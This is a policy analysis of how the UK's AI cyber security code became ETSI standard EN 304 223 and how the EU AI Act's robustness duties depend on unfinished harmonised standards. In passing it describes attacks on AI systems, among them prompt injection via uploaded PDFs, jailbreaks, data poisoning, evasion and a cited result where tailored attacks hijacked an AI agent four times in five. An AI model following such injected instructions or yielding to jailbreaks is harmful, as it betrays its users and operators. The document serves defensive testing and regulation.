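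In these percentages, a trade body's response counts the same as one person's. techUK (2024), which represents technology companies, submitted one of the 123 responses. It reported that most of the members who contributed to that response saw no need for a new national code.

Some opponents of the plan thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects, though very few gave figures.

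### What the government changed and refused

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Explain how to follow the code | Commissioned an implementation guide from the company Kainos |
| Put more detail in the code itself | Refused, to avoid being prescriptive |
| Cover the end of a system's life | Added a 13th principle |
| Replace "data controller", which has another meaning in data protection law | Changed it to "data custodian" |
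| Make the requirements mandatory | Refused for now |
| Cover ethics, bias and safety | Refused as outside the code's scope |

The government's own figures show that 45% of respondents found the draft detailed enough, 32% did not and 23% didn't know. Yet the government defended its refusal to add detail partly by stating that a majority were satisfied with the level of detail. Even among satisfied respondents, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

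Of all the principles, the testing principle lost the most material relevant to adversarial robustness. The draft had recommended red teaming "or other adversarial testing", and benchmarking throughout development. The government removed the recommendation on adversarial testing because some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and because no international framework for red teaming existed. It removed the benchmarking recommendation as too high-level. The government doesn't say how many respondents asked for either change, and 88% had supported the principle as drafted.

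However, a few respondents also suggested a provision on designing systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and the government added it. It is the most demanding provision on robustness in the text, but it does not specify how to measure robustness.

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, together with the response and the guide.

### How the code became a European standard

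| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Draft code | Proposal for comment |
| January 2025 | UK Code of Practice | Voluntary government guidance |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification |
| May 2025 | ETSI TR 104 128 | Implementation guide, with no requirements of its own |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard |

The UK government chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and it usually works fast. In its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the government committed to submitting the code and the guide to ETSI, and later updating them to match ETSI's versions. ETSI's committee on securing AI, whose members include government bodies and security experts, took about three months to turn the code into a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

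ETSI can publish a technical specification on the authority of its own committee. A European standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies, which consult the public in their own countries and then vote. Unlike people who comment on NIST guidance, these bodies can reject the text. The approval procedure for EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. In Slovenia, public comments closed on 30 November, according to iTeh's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). IoT Insider reports that the national bodies voted in favour.

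ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, published it that month and announced it on 14 January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

The wording seems to have changed little from the UK code. The final European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still refers in one definition to what "the voluntary Code" expects of companies. It also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems. The UK government had used the same odd phrase in January, presumably to mean "indirectly affected", and it stayed in the text through a specification, a public enquiry and a vote.

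### Who has to act, and when

ETSI gives duties to three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its customers' records and then deploys it would be all three.

| Stage | Principle | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians |
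| | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians |
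| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Mostly operators, with information from developers |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators |
| | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators |

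The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a requirement, marked by "shall", which a company has to meet if it claims to follow the standard. The other 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should". Most of the provisions on testing and monitoring are recommendations. Three of those ten contain a requirement, compared with 46 of the other 62.

### The provisions on attacks

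Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems and repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. ETSI recommends that threat modelling cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning and two privacy attacks: model inversion, which infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in that data. The list is open-ended, but a company using only the examples would miss evasion and prompt injection, the attacks that RobustBench and AgentDojo measure.

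If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Operators must also apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider cost and their own risk tolerance.

The European standard keeps the provision on withstanding attacks as a requirement, worded with "shall". Read literally, it is impossible to meet, since even the best classifiers on RobustBench make many mistakes under attack. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that some risk will remain whatever controls a company applies. An auditor would probably have to treat the provision as an aim.

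The protections for data and models are more concrete. Developers, operators and custodians must check and clean data and inputs, and again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Developers must keep non-public training data inside the environments used for training and development. They must also record where public training data came from, and ETSI recommends noting the web address and date of each page. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can use this record to find out whether the page was in the training set, although the record doesn't prevent poisoning.

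Developers who let customers query a model through an API must apply controls against attacks, such as a limit on query rate. Under a limit of 100 queries an hour, AutoAttack's 5,000-query black-box attack would take 50 hours on a single picture, although an attacker with ten accounts could do it in five.

The requirement on permissions is probably the most useful one for agents. An AI system that works with other systems must have only the permissions it needs for its function, and the company must assess the risk of those permissions. An auditor can check this without running an attack, for example by confirming that an email assistant meant only to summarise messages has no permission to forward them.

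The rules on monitoring are weaker. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended. A company could therefore meet the requirement without ever checking its logs, even if they recorded a successful hijacking.

### What would count as evidence of testing

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model, application and system they release to operators or users, as part of a security assessment. A second provision requires operators to test before deployment, with the developers' support. ETSI also recommends that developers and operators use independent testers with relevant technical skills.

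ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the implementation guide, suggests basing the tests on the threats in the company's threat model. It gives four examples for provision 5.2.5-1:

- A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model tests it against OWASP's list of weaknesses, especially instructions hidden in PDF files that users upload.
- A company with a fraud detector tries evasion attacks on the model and also tests the security of the surrounding software.
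- A provider of a large language model tests for jailbreaks, model extraction, memorised training data and bias, among other things.
- A small organisation that releases an open model does the same tests and publishes a summary of the results.

The guide also recommends red teaming and periodic penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The government had cut the term "red teaming" from the code, and the guide isn't binding. A small organisation can combine light red teaming by its own staff with help from volunteers.

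For the fraud detector, reasonable evidence would be a threat model that includes evasion, a test plan based on it, and a dated report that gives the version tested, the testers and the results. A record of what the company fixed afterwards would strengthen the evidence. But ETSI allows companies to meet each provision in other ways, and it states that checking conformity is outside the guide's scope.

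A separate document, ETSI TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess systems against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, so auditors did not yet have ETSI's method for checking the standard's requirements. Later that month, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems continuously as they change, which isn't specific to EN 304 223.

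Neither the standard nor the guide sets out which attacks to test, a metric or a pass mark. The guide mentions the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox but doesn't specify which of its attacks to run, with what budget or how many times. In another example, the fraud company tells operators that its detector stops fewer evasion attacks when the payments go to sellers the customer has used before, but the example includes no figures.

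### Should a standard name the tests?

The main argument for leaving the tests unspecified is that attacks change faster than standards. If ETSI had required agents to resist AgentDojo's existing attacks at least 85% of the time, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that US AISI tested would have earned a certificate, even though attacks designed for it succeeded four times out of five.

The standard also has to fit very different systems. A fraud detector can't be tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel value, nor a stop-sign classifier with a list of jailbreak prompts. A requirement to identify the threats and then test for them applies to fraud detectors, image classifiers and language models alike. It also means new work for the many businesses that had no AI-specific security practices.

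The argument against is that two companies can comply equally well and have very different products. Imagine two suppliers of fraud detectors, each testing with 1,000 fraudulent payments:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Ready-made, designed for another model | Adapted to this detector by outside specialists |
| Payments that got through at first | 50 | 400 |
| After retraining | Not retrained | 150 |
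| Attack success rate reported | 5% | 15% |

Both suppliers have done a security test and can document it, so a buyer who asked only whether they followed the standard would get the same answer from both. Supplier A reports the better figure, although B's specialists might have got hundreds of payments past A's detector too. The duty to disclose unresolved threats makes the comparison more misleading, because B has to disclose the weaknesses it found, while A may have similar ones it doesn't know about.

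ETSI could reduce this problem without naming any attacks. It could require test reports to state the threat model, the strongest attack tried, whether the testers adapted it to the system, the number of attempts and what counted as a successful attack. Those requirements would go out of date slowly and apply to any kind of model. NIST's draft on misuse risk already recommends keeping similar records. ETSI only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so A's customer may not see the 5% figure.

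ETSI (2026) plans a further document on generative AI, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications "where necessary". Its announced subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and do not include jailbreaks or prompt injection.

### Adoption so far

National bodies began adopting the standard quickly. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard, whereas the entry for a harmonised standard would.

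This is evidence that countries have met a publishing obligation, but not much evidence about what companies do. The UK government planned to monitor uptake of its code, but neither it nor ETSI appears to have published figures. The government commissioned a study of the UK market that found a significant number of firms selling security services that match parts of the code, but the study doesn't show how many companies buy them. Repeating the 2024 business survey would at least show whether the share of respondents with no AI-specific security practices has fallen from 47%.

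## The EU AI Act's robustness requirement and the standards behind it

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, and European committees are writing standards that companies could use to show that their systems do. Only one standard for the Act has been finished so far, and it covers quality management.

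### What Article 15 requires

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people at a distance, screening job applicants and managing road traffic. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment.

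The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lives. For robustness, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. For cybersecurity, they must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

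Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. The Act puts adversarial robustness mainly under cybersecurity, so a European standard with "robustness" in its title may be mostly about accidents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research.

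The cybersecurity paragraph names five problems:

- **Data poisoning**, or tampering with the training data.
- **Model poisoning**, or tampering with ready-made components that the developer uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples**, or inputs designed to cause a mistake. The Act also calls this model evasion.
- **Confidentiality attacks**, which are roughly NIST's privacy attacks.
- **Model flaws**, which are weaknesses, not attacks. Article 15 does not define them.

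The Act requires providers, meaning companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these problems "where appropriate". Prompt injection is not on the list, though an injected instruction is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake.

Article 15 specifies no test or pass mark. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with measurement institutes and others, but does not require anyone to finish a benchmark by a given date. This provision covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity, although Article 15 addresses attacks on AI models under its cybersecurity requirements.

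Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. Buyers should therefore get some information about the system's resistance to attack, but providers could report it using different metrics, such as robust accuracy or attack success rate.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

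The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The strictest duties on general-purpose models are in Article 55, which covers models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full amended text of both articles.

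| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Not named, though compliance is hard to show without it | Required, with records |
| Aim | Keep the system working as intended | Find and reduce systemic risks |
| Main supervisor | National authorities | European Commission |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

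Article 55 covers a jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a chatbot, and Article 15 covers an altered scan that hides a tumour from diagnostic software. If a company builds a high-risk system on another developer's language model, that developer's tests under Article 55 don't replace the company's own.

Article 55 doesn't specify the tests either. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate their models with methods such as red teaming. They also agree to make safeguards robust against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes the safeguards, and to bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The code sets no maximum attack success rate, and developers decide for themselves what level of risk they will accept.

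Signing has limited legal effect. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards and common specifications do. The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards.

### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

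A standard for the Act normally passes through six steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on listed subjects. According to slides from the Council of the EU, it first did so in May 2023, before the Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. It replaced that request in 2025.
2. **Drafting.** The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. Experts join through their national standards body. Commission staff also attend the working groups and assess whether drafts meet the request.
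3. **Public enquiry.** National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. Anyone in a member country can comment without joining the national body, as the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)
4. **Formal vote.** National bodies vote yes or no on the revised text.
5. **Assessment and citation.** The Commission checks the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
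6. **Presumption of conformity.** Authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the last step shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short.

The European Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A standard that covered poisoning but not evasion would therefore give no presumption about evasion.

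In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure because the drafts were late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group to finish the texts, and a rule that lets a standard skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then addressed only in the next version. The two bodies call these measures exceptional and temporary. The changes save months, but if a commenter notices that a clause allows testing with weak attacks, the clause could still gain legal force before anyone corrects it.

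### The state of the drafts

In these titles, "pr" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry in mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In preparation |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In preparation in July 2026 |

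CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard as the first standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. These dates show that the procedure can be completed, and that the last stage, from adoption to legal effect, can take about three months. But even a company with an excellent quality management system can have a classifier that is not robust to adversarial inputs, such as a sticker placed on an object.

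The robustness standard is the furthest behind. prEN 18229-2 used to cover both accuracy and robustness, but JTC 21 has since divided that work. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to the Luxembourg government's data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy is now part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is part 5. The catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project and lists no draft.

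Some sources still use the old numbering. DIN lists a draft of part 2 for January 2027 with "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the summary describes transparency, so the draft probably contains little about robustness. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, also refers readers to part 2.

The cybersecurity draft is more relevant to attacks. According to iTeh's catalogue, it went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date of 27 August 2025. DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the enquiry's result.

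CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is on sale, and a free sample contains the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. The draft follows Article 15 closely, with clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in the Act. A separate testing clause covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and red teaming. The part on adversarial testing has headings for choosing the relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. These are most of the elements of a threat model, and EN 304 223 does not require companies to report them.

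The last section of the testing clause, "Acceptance criteria", is the closest thing to a pass mark in any of these documents. At less than a page, it is too short to give thresholds for every kind of system and attack, so it probably leaves providers to set and justify their own. The draft also lists no normative references (other standards a company must follow to comply), so it doesn't require anyone to use ISO/IEC 24029 or a particular set of attacks.

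The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", whereas the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A large sticker on a road sign fits the Act's wording better than the draft's. The draft's separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to include the sticker, but a provider looking for the cheapest test might prefer the narrower definition.

The introduction offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, and a provider may replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

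### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, and moved both:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
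| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

For many products, the delay will be longer in practice. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A design from 2027 with no protection against evasion could therefore stay on sale for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

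### An example: cameras in a road tunnel

Suppose a company makes software that monitors a motorway tunnel and closes the entrance when it detects a stopped vehicle. Managing road traffic is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the software is meant to prevent accidents, so it is a high-risk safety component. A private firm operates the tunnel. All the figures below are invented.

In December 2026, the company does not yet have to show anything under Article 15. If it launches a new design after 2 December 2027, it will need evidence on each point. The right-hand column describes what none of the cited standards settles today.

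| Requirement | Evidence the company could offer | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of stopped vehicles found, and false alarms per month | Which metrics to use, and the minimum |
| Robustness | The same figures with smoke, dirty lenses or failed lights, and a backup if a camera fails | Which conditions to test, and how far performance may fall |
| Evasion | Tests with patterns on vehicles and with altered video | Attack strength, the attacker's knowledge, and a pass mark |
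| Poisoning | Records of where the training video and any ready-made model came from, and a search for backdoors | How much searching is enough |
| Confidentiality | Limits on queries, and an attempt to copy the model | How much an attacker may learn |

The third row is the hardest. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, so the company decides that the software must find at least 85% of stopped vehicles under attack. It then tests 1,000 video clips. The software finds 980 of the vehicles without an attack, 900 when a black-box attacker covers each vehicle with a printed pattern, and 620 when a white-box attacker designs the pattern.

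The software passes if the company assumes a black-box attacker and fails if it assumes a white-box one. The company could argue that outsiders will never see its model. An authority could reply that the company built it from a free public model, which an attacker can download and study. Article 15 requires measures suited to "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and either side could cite that wording in its favour.

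The company can use ETSI's standard, ISO/IEC 24029 or AESIA's guide to help show that it complies, but none of them gives a presumption of conformity. AESIA wrote its guide partly to provide guidance until harmonised standards are available. If the software is also covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, complying with that law can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the company's formal declaration covers those requirements.

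For this use, the company can carry out the assessment itself. A company that identifies faces at a distance can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, so it loses that option while these are missing. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product includes high-risk AI can use that option only if the standards or common specifications it follows cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including robustness. Until they do, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body for the assessment, and that body won't have a harmonised test for robustness either.

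### Should the law wait for standards?

EU legislators justified the delay by saying that both the standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were late. They argued in Regulation 2026/1744 that keeping the original date would have greatly increased costs, and that missing guidance could lead countries to interpret the rules differently. Companies rely on harmonised standards, which *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". The paper draws on interviews with 23 organisations, including the AI developers Mistral and Helsing.

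The case against delaying the robustness requirement until the standards are ready is that the standards are voluntary and companies can understand the requirement without them. A company can already hire people to attack its system, fix the weaknesses they find and record the results. Waiting for the standards would also give companies with experts on the committee writing them less reason to finish quickly.

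Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the delay for the opposite reason, because Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed those demands without changing them. That is a little harsh, since legislators did simplify some paperwork and move machinery elsewhere, but they did not change the wording of Article 15.

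The Commission had originally proposed to start the high-risk rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two current dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which was probably better because companies can plan for them and a committee cannot postpone them by missing a deadline. There is a risk of a second delay, because the robustness project began less than 16 months before December 2027, and the cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry three years after the Commission's first request. JTC 21 can reuse its earlier work on robustness, but it would have to move much faster than it has so far.

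The Commission could fall back on common specifications, but it would need to start soon for them to be of much use to companies by December 2027.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that the Act leaves important decisions to committees in which industry has the most people and money. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect EU principles on transparency and participation. On the same day it asked for documents showing which organisations JTC 21's experts belong to. It later took its objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

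Defenders reply that the committee is open. According to the Council of the EU's slides, participants include researchers, consumers and non-governmental organisations, they have to agree on the text collectively, and a task group helps under-represented groups take part. Trade unions publish a regular newsletter on the work. The Commission also makes the final decision, because a standard has no special legal effect unless the Commission cites it.

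These replies show that other groups can take part, but not how much influence they have. A consumer group with one expert can't attend every working group when 35 documents are unfinished. The campaigners asked for figures on who employs the experts, which would help settle the argument. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

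As with NIST's guidance, industry's influence also comes partly from its expertise. That influence is most dangerous in clauses such as the acceptance criteria, where a company's interest in an easy test conflicts with the public's interest in a hard one.

### Can anyone measure "appropriate"?

Another criticism is that nobody can measure what Article 15 requires. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. A tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates, all of which depend on the use, the data and the model. The Commission recognises in its request that providers need a range of technical options, but the planned standards apply to every sector and don't yet offer that detail. The paper proposes several layers of standards, in which more specific standards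 add context to the general ones.

People usually defend the Act's word "appropriate" much as they defend the absence of tests in EN 304 223, by arguing that no single figure could suit tunnel cameras, recruitment software and medical scanners. Requiring complete resistance to attack would rule out even the best classifier on RobustBench.

Both sides have a point, because deciding what is "appropriate" takes both a measurement and a judgement. The tunnel company can measure that its software finds 62% of stopped vehicles under a white-box attack, but it can't use a benchmark to decide whether 62% is enough. That depends on how likely such an attack is, how many people it could kill and whether a human operator is also watching the screens. A standard for tunnel cameras could still require every supplier to run the same attack and report the result in the same way, so that an authority would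 be judging comparable figures.
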